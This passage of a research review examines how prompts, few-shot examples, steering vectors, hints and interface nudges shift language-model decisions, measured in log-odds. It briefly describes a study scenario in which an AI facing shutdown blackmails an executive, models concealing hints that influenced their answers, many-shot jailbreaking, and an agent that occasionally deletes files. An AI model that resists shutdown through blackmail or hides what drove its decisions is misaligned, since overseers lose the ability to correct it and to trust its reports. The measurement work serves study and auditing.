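$$\text{log-odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{log-odds}}}.$$

The equation has no term that multiplies $m$ by $N$, so if it is right, steering moves the whole learning curve up or down by a constant number of nats without changing its shape. The parameter $a$ is again the steerability slope. In theory, $a$ equals the squared length of the persona's true direction, but the vectors used in practice only approximate that direction, so the researchers estimate $a$ from the data.

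### How well it fits

Bigelow and colleagues estimated the four parameters for each combination of model and persona. Each estimate used 725 averages, one for each pairing of 29 strengths with 25 example counts between 0 and 128, and each average came from 100 random selections of examples. They left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the equation to the rest, and predicted the missing values.

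| Task | Model | Correlation on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Five personas | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 |
| Five personas | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 |
| Five personas | Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 |
| Personas | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Personas models adopt easily | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 |
| Relabelled sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 |

The easily adopted personas include an interest in science and an interest in music. In the sentiment task, the model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt swap the labels, and the model has to learn their new meanings. The vector points from the normal labelling to the swapped one. This task needed many more examples than the personas. It also has three answers instead of two, so the good fit suggests that the equation can still hold when its first assumption is not fully met.

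A correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. Models took on these personas after fairly few examples, so many of the 725 values lie near 100%, and any S-shaped curve in roughly the right place would correlate well with them. Predicting the number of examples at which the model crosses 50% is a harder test, and the correlations were still very good, at 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. However, most of the strengths left out of the fit lay between strengths included in it, and each persona had its own four parameters. The equation can therefore fill gaps in an experiment, but it can't predict how a model will respond to an untested persona.

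### How many examples a vector is worth

Consider an invented case with $a = 2$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so that

$$\text{log-odds} = 2m - 4 + \sqrt{N}.$$

Without steering, the choice reaches 50% when $\sqrt{N} = 4$, which takes 16 examples. With the vector at strength 1, it reaches 50% when $\sqrt{N} = 2$, which takes 4 examples, so the vector has the same effect there as 12 more examples.

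Elsewhere on the curve the exchange rate is different. To match $N$ examples plus the vector, an unsteered prompt needs $(\sqrt{N} + 2)^2$ examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Probability without the vector | Probability with the vector | Examples needed to match it unsteered | Worth of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 4 | 4 examples |
| 4 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 16 | 12 examples |
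| 16 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 36 | 20 examples |
| 64 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 100 | 36 examples |

The vector adds 2 nats in every row. Its worth in examples rises because the examples get weaker: the first one adds 1 nat and the seventeenth adds 0.12. More generally, a small increase in strength replaces examples at the rate

$$\frac{a\,N^{\alpha}}{\gamma\,(1-\alpha)}$$

per unit of strength, which here is $4\sqrt{N}$. Only if $\alpha$ were zero, so that every example counted equally, would there be one exchange rate for the whole curve.

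The rate also changes with strength. At the 50% mark, the first unit of strength replaces 12 examples and the second replaces the remaining 4. Saying that a vector replaces a dozen examples is therefore not very informative without a strength and a starting point, while the figure of 2 nats applies throughout the table.

With 4 examples in the prompt, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 1.5 takes the choice from 27% to 73%. Bigelow and colleagues suggest using the equation to predict where such sudden changes will occur, for instance in *many-shot jailbreaking*, where a long series of example replies gets a model to act against its safety training.

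### Cases the equation doesn't cover

The fifth assumption is the hardest to accept. It implies that a vector shifts every question by the same number of nats, but Braun and colleagues found that a third of questions moved in the wrong direction. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, where such differences cancel out, and they acknowledge that the equation describes averages better than raw data. The value of $a$ therefore can't reliably predict how a vector will affect a single decision.

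Averaging probabilities across prompts can also bias $a$ itself. Suppose a model chooses the persona's answer 10% of the time after half of the prompts and 90% after the other half, and a vector adds 2 nats to the log-odds in both cases. The probabilities become 45% and 98.5%, so the average rises from 50% to 72%. The shift calculated from these averages is only 0.93 nats.

Other limits come from the choice of models and methods. Three of the four models that the equation fitted well have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all the vectors came from averaging differences between examples. Steering worked well in only one layer or a few neighbouring ones (around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B). In phi-4-mini, another small model, it had no clear effect. The equation can describe that case with $a$ set to zero, but then the vector can't match the effect of even one example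 at any strength.

Another result fits poorly with the idea that examples and vectors push a model along the same path. Bigelow and colleagues built vectors from prompts that already contained several examples in character, and scaled them to the length of the ordinary vector. These vectors worked less well than the ordinary one, although one might expect them to work better. The researchers have no explanation for this.

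$N$ counts interchangeable examples that all point the same way, so a single argument or retrieved document has no natural value of $N$. It could enter the equation as another term in nats, but whether that term simply adds to the steering term would have to be tested separately, because the good fit for examples doesn't guarantee it.

### Matching a prompt inside one attention head

The equation compares only the effects of prompts and vectors on the final answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask whether a vector can reproduce what a prompt does inside the model. They start with a single attention head, which outputs a weighted average of what the earlier tokens pass on:

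$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$ and $v_j$ is the information it passes on. Suppose the last word of a question has weight 3 and passes on 0, while all the words before it have a total weight of 6 and pass on 2. Adding an instruction token with weight 1 that passes on 4 gives

$$o = \frac{6\times 2 + 3\times 0 + 1\times 4}{6+3+1} = 1.6.$$

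Steering can produce the same output without the instruction. If it changes the last word so that the word has weight 4 and passes on 1, the word contributes as much as the instruction and the original last word did together. The head then computes (12 + 4)/10, which is also 1.6.

Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable change to the last word exists whenever some direction in its activation alters how much attention the word receives without altering what it passes on. They extend the proof to longer prompts and to steering at several positions. The change they construct depends on the prompt, the rest of the text and the attending token. Later tokens weigh the context differently, so the match can fail for them. The match still holds if the later token differs from the original attending token only in certain directions. For one prompt token and one steered token, this rules out at most two of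 the head's dimensions. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to the distance from the cases that match.

Longer prompts and more steered tokens add further restrictions. In tests on the open model OLMo 3 7B, the errors grew with that distance and tended to grow with the number of tokens, as the theory suggests.

The proof covers one head in one layer and holds the other activations fixed. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that a steered model and a prompted one are equivalent as a whole, or that they would write the same text. An ordinary steering vector, which is the same for every question, doesn't have to equal the tailored change in the proof, although the researchers report that the two are highly correlated. We also can't tell from a match inside one head how many nats either input contributes to a decision.

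Their analysis does give an exchange rate between strength and the number of steered tokens. Steering a set of tokens $S$ at strength $\lambda$ has roughly the same effect on a head as steering one token $j$ at strength

$$\beta^{*} = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

For example, steering four tokens with equal attention weights at strength 0.1 each corresponds to steering one token at strength 0.4. A reported strength is therefore incomplete without the number of tokens that received the vector.

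This led Zhu and Zhu to *Prefix Steering*, which applies an ordinary steering vector only to the last token of the prompt, or to a span of five tokens starting there. Across four models and five tasks, it often kept much of the control that comes from steering every token, while reducing accuracy on general questions less. It also affected the format of final answers that came after long reasoning. Zhu and Zhu can't yet tell whether the effect persists in the model's activations or only in the words the model has already written.

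Prefix Steering beat prompting on only some behaviors. Prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting mathematical answers in a box, while steering gave more control over safety and over giving those answers in plain text. Models may already tend to box their answers, which a prompt for plain text would have to overcome.

### Which behaviours favour steering

Bas and Novak compared prompting and steering on Llama 3.1 8B for five types of behaviour. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each response showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100. These are the averages for four of the types:

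| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth type, style and format, varied too much to summarise. Steering worked well for double spacing but not for capital letters. Bas and Novak think a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply facts. A prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model draw on what it knows about her life, while a "Marie Curie" vector mainly changes the tone. They steered only at layer 15, so steering at other layers might work better for these behaviours.

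The near ties in the first two rows don't account for side effects. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the question fell to 44, from around 80. These averages cover all the trials, so they may include strengths that were too high to be useful. Even so, a fair comparison should match steering and prompting on how much they reduce coherence and relevance.

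Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, kept the damage small and measured three kinds of input in the same unit. They added details to dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, such as making the person in need a family member instead of a stranger. Across 22 models, these details typically made breaking the rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely.

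The researchers then tried to amplify or mute the effect of the detail in Llama-3.1-8B, using either a vector at strengths from −5 to 5 or a system prompt. At strength 5, the vector amplified the effect more than the prompt did for all three kinds of detail. At −5, it also muted the effect more for two of the three, but not for details that spell out the benefits of breaking the rule. Steering lowered scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points. The comparison depends partly on the researchers' choice to stop at −5 and 5, because only the vector has a numerical strength they could adjust.

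### Comparing at equal coherence

To account for side effects, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, adjusted the strength of each steering method until the text was as coherent as the prompted text. They then compared how strongly the text showed the target trait, which was evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up.

Heyman and Vandeputte also built better vectors. They measured a prompt's effect at each token by subtracting the model's activations without the prompt from its activations with it. The effect was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others, whereas an ordinary vector pushes equally on all of them. They therefore trained vectors to reproduce the prompt's effect, some with a constant strength and others with a strength that varied by token depending on the model's activations.

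| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| System prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, strength set per token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

At equal coherence, the ordinary vector does much worse than the prompt in all three models, while the best trained vectors match or beat the prompt. So the near ties that Bas and Novak found with ordinary vectors would probably become clear leads for prompting if the steered text had to be as coherent as the prompted text. How researchers build a vector can matter more than whether they steer or prompt, so any figure comparing the two methods applies only to the vector and prompt tested.

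### Using a prompt and a vector together

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested whether models follow formatting instructions, such as dividing a response into sections. They report accuracy with no instruction, with a prompt, with a trained vector in one layer, and with both. We can use these results to check whether the effects of the prompt and the vector add in log-odds, as those of examples and vectors do in the equation of Bigelow and colleagues. The last column gives the accuracy expected if the two effects added.

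| Model | Neither | Prompt | Vector | Both | Expected from adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9% | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 97.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 95.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 97.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4% | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 98.9% |

Adding the separate log-odds shifts from the prompt and the vector overestimates their joint shift in every model, though by much less than adding percentage points would. For Phi-3-mini, the prompt alone shifts the log-odds by 2.97 nats and the vector alone by 2.53, for a sum of 5.50, but the two together shift them by only 4.18. In all four models, the joint shift is between 70% and 76% of the sum.

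One likely reason is that the vector partly repeats information already in the prompt, because the researchers trained it on responses to prompts with the same instructions. The figures are also averages over twelve kinds of instruction. Some of these include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a vector for the general instruction can't convey, so for those the vector probably adds little to the prompt.

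## Decisions reached through written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For these models, the probability of the answer token no longer describes the decision. Suppose an assistant recommends the cheaper of two hotels in 30% of its runs. By the time it reaches the answer in any single run, its reasoning has usually settled on one hotel, so the probability of "cheaper" is close to 0% or 100%. The 30% is an average over all the reasoning texts the assistant might have written. With $x$ for the prompt and $r$ for the reasoning,

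$$p(A\mid x) = \sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(A\mid x,r).$$

An input can change both parts of this sum. For example, a hotel review may change the reasoning the assistant writes, and it may also change which answer the assistant gives after the same reasoning.

### Total and direct effects

The *total effect* of an input is the change in the decision when the model does everything again with the input in place, including the reasoning. For the *direct effect*, the experimenter adds the input but keeps the reasoning that the model wrote without it. For the *indirect effect*, the experimenter leaves the input out but supplies the reasoning that the model wrote with it. Here are invented probabilities of an answer that a hint suggests:

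| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 10% | 40% |
| Prompt with the hint | 25% | 67% |

The direct effect is 15 percentage points, the indirect effect is 30 and the total effect is 57. In log-odds, they are 1.10, 1.79 and 2.89 nats, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total in this example, though real effects don't have to.

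Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the direct and indirect effects of hints in three small models, using reasoning that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for every model and question set, and was often about as large as the direct effect. When the prompt's metadata gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect one. In Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint's indirect effect was negative, so the reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

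A common scale should use the total effect, because it describes what happens when someone adds the input. Measuring it requires only final answers, so the procedure is the same for a document, an argument and a steering vector (which stays on while the model reasons). An input that works entirely through the reasoning has a direct effect of zero, however often it changes the decision. Direct effects are still useful for finding out how an input works.

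### Counting answers

To estimate a total effect, the experimenter runs the model $n$ times with the input and $n$ times without it, with fresh reasoning each time. If the model chooses an option $k$ times, its estimated log-odds are $\ln[k/(n-k)]$. The estimated probability has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a small change in probability changes the log-odds by $1/[p(1-p)]$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives

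$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{log-odds}) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

With 100 answers, a number that *Thought Anchors*, *Thought Branches* (both below) and *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) all use, the errors are:

| Probability | Standard error (points) | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 7.5% | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 0.71 |

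Rare choices have the smallest standard error in percentage points but the largest in nats. The standard error of a shift is the square root of the sum of the two conditions' squared errors. With 100 answers per condition, the shift of 1.386 nats from 50% to 80% has a standard error of 0.32, so that sample is plenty. The same shift from 2% to 7.5% has a standard error of 0.81 and could easily be chance. Reducing the error at 2% to 0.20 takes about 1,280 answers.

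The formula fails for very rare choices. A choice made 2% of the time has a 13% chance of never appearing in 100 answers. If an agent deletes a customer's files in 0.01% of runs, getting even a standard error of 0.5 nats takes 40,000 runs. In such cases, reporting the counts and an upper limit on the rate is more honest than reporting a shift in nats. An experimenter can also start from a more balanced choice, as Buecheler and colleagues did by raising the price of the favoured product.

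For closed models that reveal no probabilities, counting answers is the only option. Open models do provide token probabilities, but most of this advantage disappears once they reason, because each probability applies to only one reasoning text. If nearly all of these probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, averaging them over many texts is hardly more precise than counting answers.

The formula also covers only the randomness in answers to one prompt. An estimate of an input's effect across tasks has to include the variation between tasks too, which is often larger.

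### Qwen3-32B with and without thinking

Zheng and colleagues tested whether thinking before answering makes a model harder to sway with irrelevant text. They repeated their 24 organisational decisions on Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off. The table gives the rate of less cautious choices, with the shifts converted to log-odds.

| Passage | Rate, thinking off | Rate, thinking on | Shift, thinking off (nats) | Shift, thinking on (nats) |
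|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 33.3% | | |
| Failures | 15.0% | 3.1% | −1.30 | −2.74 |
| Successes | 70.6% | 88.1% | +1.31 | +2.70 |

In percentage points, thinking increased the effect of successes from 31 to 55, but the effect of failures only from 24 to 30, an increase that could be due to chance. In log-odds, both effects roughly doubled. The results for failures differ between the two scales because, with thinking on, the rate could fall by at most 33.3 points before reaching zero. The log-odds effect of failures with thinking on, −2.74, is less reliable than the other figures because changing the 3.1% rate by one point in either direction would change it by 0.3 to 0.4 nats.

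The researchers also read a non-random selection of 48 reasoning texts. In all 48, the model used the passage to support the recommended action, and in 25 it did so after acknowledging a limitation of the evidence. In one, the model wrote that the passage showed a correlation and not a rule, then used it to justify publishing a text after a single proofread. In another, it wrote that the arts centre in the task belonged to the same system as the organisations in the passage, although nothing in the prompt supported this.

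### Two nudges, two kinds of agent

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had 3,600 agents use a browser to shop in a simulated online grocery shop. Each agent bought six products, choosing each one from a pair. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning off and half with high reasoning effort. A third of the agents saw a neutral shop, a third found one product in each pair already selected (a *default*), and a third saw a label marking one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category (*social influence*).

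Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, ran nearly the same experiment with *decision models*, a new kind of model that writes no text and only gives a probability for each available option. They tested Jev from TypeSafe AI, Decision-1 from Microsoft and d1 from Liquid AI, with 600 runs each. Both studies used logistic regression, so the coefficients are log-odds shifts:

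| Agent | Default (nats) | Social influence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, reasoning off | 2.48 | 3.32 |
| Language models, high reasoning | 1.85 | 3.91 |
| Decision models, pooled | 5.52 | 1.99 |
| Jev | 9.41 | 1.62 |
| Decision-1 | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| d1 | 5.25 | 3.23 |

Reasoning weakened the default by 0.63 nats and strengthened social influence by 0.59. In estimated probabilities, the share of agents keeping the default fell from 92% to 86%, while the share following the label rose from 96% to 98%. The two changes are about equal in nats, but one is three times the other in points. (The odds ratios that Halimeh and colleagues emphasise, 8.70 for defaults and 37.24 for social influence, average the two reasoning settings.)

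These averages combine very different results from individual models. High reasoning lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of keeping the default from 84% to 48%, the rate expected with no nudge. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate of following the label from 91% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the label every time in both settings, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning affected it.

Social influence had a larger effect than the default on language models, but the default had the larger effect on all three decision models. Kaltenpoth and colleagues connect this to the theory that fast, automatic thinking is more prone to defaults. But the lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because social influence also had the larger effect on language models with reasoning off. The studies also differ slightly in their task wording and browser software, as the researchers point out, and an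 agent that moves on to the next page without changing anything keeps the default.

Jev kept the default an estimated 99.9% of the time, which is about 7 nats above its rate without a nudge in log-odds. Its regression coefficient is higher, at 9.41, with a standard deviation of 2.73, because data with almost no exceptions can rule out a small shift but not a very large one. The coefficient therefore depends partly on the regression's prior assumptions about plausible effects. The simple average of the three models' default coefficients is 6.12, compared with a pooled estimate of 5.52, whereas the two methods agree for social influence.

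The coefficients also mean something different for the two kinds of agent. The decision-model agents always took the option with the highest probability, so their choices varied only because the products and their order varied. A default that raised an option's probability from 51% to 99% on a page would not have changed these results. Using the models' probabilities instead of their choices would have given a log-odds shift for every page.

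### Resampling the reasoning

Researchers can also look for the point in the reasoning at which the answer becomes fixed. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems:

1. Take a finished reasoning text and pick a sentence.
2. Run the model 100 times from just after the sentence and record the answers.
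3. Run it 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it writes something else there. Keep only the runs where the replacement differs in meaning.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of answers.

Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations instead ranked highest under an older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Like a direct effect, this method leaves out any influence a sentence has through what the model writes later.

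A model may also return to an idea after the experimenter removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea no longer came back. In their scenario, an AI system facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. Sentences about the system's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the decision, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a two-way choice near 50%, that would be a shift of about 0.1 nats in log-odds. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

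The same study found that handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning had little effect on the decision, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced at the same point had much more. This is another reason to measure total effects, which use only reasoning that the model writes.

To see how a hint affects answers through the model's reasoning, Macar and colleagues selected 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they took one reasoning text that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question *without* the hint and the first few sentences of that text, and let it finish 100 times. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The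 hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, so it seems to have reconsidered less.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, replace KL divergence with a signed measure, the change in the probability of the final answer. They estimate this probability from 50 runs after each step. In one geometry solution, a step that found a sign error raised the probability from 52% to 94%, a change of 2.7 nats in log-odds, while an earlier step with similar wording had no effect. Language models that read the reasoning were poor at identifying which steps mattered.

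Another experiment used accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. The small model Qwen3-1.7B said the author was not in the wrong in 37% of cases, and in 95% when the prompt included a hint to that effect. Without the hint, 58% of its reasoning texts contained at least one step that changed the probability of the answer by more than 10 percentage points, compared with only 15% with the hint. In the published example, the answer was practically certain before the reasoning began.

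This looks like the opposite of the gradual influence in *Thought Branches*, but Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt, where it could determine the answer by itself, while Macar and colleagues removed it to test the effect of the reasoning alone. The 10-point threshold also excludes small steps and any step from a high starting point. A rise from 95% to 99% is a shift of 1.65 nats but doesn't count, and 50 runs couldn't measure it reliably anyway.

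### Influences the model doesn't mention

Auditors could skip most of these runs if models reported which inputs had influenced their decisions. Reasoning models often mention a hint in their reasoning, but much less often in their answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95.5% and 72.5%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports overall rates of 87.8% in the reasoning and 32.8% in the answer for cases where the hint had influenced the answer. In more than half of these cases, therefore, only someone with access to the reasoning could have noticed the hint.

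Rates of mention depend a lot on the models and on how researchers detect a mention. In Zaman and Srivastava's main tests, a judge model found no mention of the hint in at least 80% of the reasoning texts behind a changed answer. But the judge found only 31% of the mentions that the researchers identified by hand. Zaman and Srivastava also argue that much of the omission is due to brevity, because a mention often appears if the model tries again. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a 13% chance of a mention in each attempt would be enough to produce it.

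A missing mention doesn't mean that the reasoning played no part. In another test by Macar and colleagues, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in a name suggesting a Black woman or a white man. Models almost never mention this kind of bias. Yet differences in which kinds of sentence appeared in the reasoning, such as remarks that the applicant was overqualified, accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average across eight résumés. (That figure comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence of causation than resampling.)

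Whether a model mentions an input also depends on where the input appears. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's leanings, for instance that the user is politically conservative. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the user's preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it. In every model, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B.

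An auditor who ranked inputs by how often models mention them would therefore underrate tool results. Suppose half of all answers follow the preference whether the user or a tool states it, but the reasoning records this in 80% of those answers when the user states it and in 40% when a tool does. The two inputs are equally strong, yet the unrecorded cases are 10% of all answers for the user's message and 30% for the tool result. Asking models to report their sources does not reliably fix this. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap in unrecorded cases narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In some of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models that followed the user's message acknowledged doing so less often.

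## Comparing shifts across models and tasks

A shift of one nat multiplies the odds by 2.72 for every model and task. Equal shifts can still mean different things, because a model that chooses more randomly shows smaller shifts from the same inputs. Some ways of averaging over questions can also shrink a shift to a fraction of its size.

### The scale factor

The conditional logit fixes the size of the random term in each option's utility. Letting the size vary gives

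$$U_j = V_j + \sigma\,\varepsilon_j,$$

where a larger $\sigma$ means a more random chooser. Dividing everything by $\sigma$ doesn't change which option has the highest utility, so choices reveal only $V_j/\sigma$. A regression that seems to estimate a weight $\beta$ therefore estimates $\beta/\sigma$, and the unknown multiplier $1/\sigma$ is the *scale factor*.

Suppose an endorsement shifts choices by 2 nats in one model and by 1 nat in another. The second model may give endorsements half the weight, or it may give them the same weight and be twice as random. Both descriptions predict the same choices. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, warned sociologists that this makes it risky to compare log-odds effects across groups, samples or periods, even when the equations contain the same variables.

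Ratios within one model escape the problem, because $\sigma$ appears in both weights and cancels. If a document shifts a model's decision by 2 nats and an argument shifts it by 1, the document has twice the effect whatever the model's randomness, provided the task and settings are the same. (A price equivalent is a ratio of this kind.)

With several attributes, we can at least test whether randomness explains the whole difference between two models. If it does, all the weights should differ by the same factor. In the shopping experiment of Besbes and colleagues, GPT-4.1's weights on ratings, reviews and sponsored labels were all 1.7 to 1.8 times Claude Sonnet 4's, which fits a difference in randomness. But its weights on the endorsement and the top row were smaller than Claude's, so the two models must also differ in what they respond to.

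Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, replied to Mood that researchers often can interpret odds ratios as they do. This seems right when the question is about behaviour. If a document multiplies one model's odds of approving a loan by seven and another's by three, the first model's odds changed more. The scale factor matters when someone concludes from this that the first model gives documents more weight than other considerations.

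### Sampling temperature

Language models have a setting that acts as a scale factor. *Temperature*, $T$, divides every token score before the softmax, so

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_k} = \frac{z_i - z_k}{T}.$$

Halving the temperature doubles every log-odds between tokens, and so doubles every shift. Here is one input measured at four temperatures:

| Temperature | Without the input | With the input | Effect (points) | Shift (nats) |
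|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 20 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 30.8% | 69.2% | 38 | 1.62 |
| 0.25 | 16.5% | 83.5% | 67 | 3.24 |

The token scores are the same in every row. At temperature 0 the model always gives its top answer, and the shift in this example is infinite. Percentage points also depend on temperature, so switching units doesn't help. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) shows the same dependence in simulated nappy purchases. Sampled choices exaggerated the leading brand's share below temperature 1, and the shares evened out above it.

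The doubling rule is exact only for a choice made in a single token. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) had GPT-4o describe gambles on draws from urns and then choose between them. He fitted a choice model with one sensitivity parameter, a scale factor that multiplies each gamble's expected utility.

| Temperature | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
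| Fitted sensitivity | 110 | 107 | 100 | 84 | 52 |

Raising the temperature fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5, only halves the sensitivity, probably because the fit treats every choice that expected utility can't explain as randomness, and much of that apparent randomness remains at temperature 0. The temperature also affected the descriptions. Helzner detected no trend for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but he calculated that on one of the two tasks the experiment could have reliably detected only a change large enough to roughly halve the sensitivity. He accepts only comparisons within one experimental design and rejects any general ranking of the two models.

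Setting every model to temperature 1 doesn't equalise them either. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) looked for the temperature at which each model's answers best matched the spread of students' answers. Larger models tended to put almost all their probability on one option, so they needed higher temperatures. An input may therefore shift a larger model by more nats just because that model's scores are further apart.

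Relative results are much more stable. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), the average preferences fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. *GYROval* (2026) compared eleven models' cultural values at temperature 0 and at the vendors' recommended settings, and the models' rankings hardly changed (Kendall's *W* = 0.96).

To compare models, an experimenter can give each one the same standard input, such as a fixed one-line instruction, and report other shifts as multiples of the shift it causes. This removes the scale factor, but every result then depends on how each model responds to the standard input. If that instruction has little effect on one model's decisions, the effects of its other inputs will look very large.

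### Averages that shrink a shift

As the steering example showed, an input that adds exactly 2 nats on every question can appear to add only 0.93 when the shift is calculated from average probabilities. The loss grows as the questions' baselines move apart:

| Baselines of the two questions | Average before | Average after | Shift of the averages (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 88.1% | 2.00 |
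| 30% and 70% | 50% | 85.3% | 1.76 |
| 10% and 90% | 50% | 71.8% | 0.93 |
| 1% and 99% | 50% | 53.4% | 0.14 |

An input of the same strength looks fourteen times weaker in the last row than in the first, because a question at 99% has almost no room to rise and one at 1% needs a much larger push to reach the middle.

Statisticians call this property *noncollapsibility*. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, illustrate it with a treatment that raises the response rate from 60% to 80% in one group of patients and from 20% to 40% in another group of equal size. The odds ratio is 2.67 in each group but 2.25 in the combined population, where the rate rises from 40% to 60%. The difference in rates is 20 percentage points in each group and overall, so percentage points don't have this problem.

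The overall odds ratio can differ from the one within each group even without bias or faulty randomisation. Greenland and colleagues stress that both are correct, and that the mistake is to read the overall one as an estimate of the effect within a group. Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) add that the difference can be very large when the factor that separates the groups strongly predicts the outcome. For language models, that factor is usually the question, since one question may start at 2% and the next at 97%.

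Mood's simulations indicate how large the loss usually is. The true effect of one variable was 1 nat per unit, and Mood left out a second variable that affected the outcome but was unrelated to the first. The estimate fell to 0.95 nats when the missing variable's effect was 0.5, to 0.84 when it was 1, and to 0.61 when it was 2.

Averaging can also hide the effect of temperature. If we halve the temperature in the example with baselines of 10% and 90%, the baselines become 1.2% and 98.8%, and the input adds 4 nats to each question instead of 2. The average now goes from 50% to 70.1%, a shift of 0.85 nats, which is slightly less than at the original temperature.

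Which average to report depends on its use. To compare inputs, find exchange rates or test additivity, researchers should calculate the log-odds shift on each question and average the shifts, which gives 2 nats here. To say how many decisions will change, they should average the probabilities and report the difference in percentage points, which is 22 here. The 0.93-nat figure describes the pooled odds for this mix of questions, so it isn't comparable with a figure from a different set.

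Calculating a shift for each question takes more data. The calculation is easy with token probabilities, but with ten sampled answers per question, many rates will be 0% or 100%, which have infinite log-odds. A regression can avoid this problem by assuming that the questions' baselines come from a common distribution and estimating one shift for all of them. If the shift varies between questions, the regression should also estimate how much it varies.

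### Do the effects of prompt elements add?

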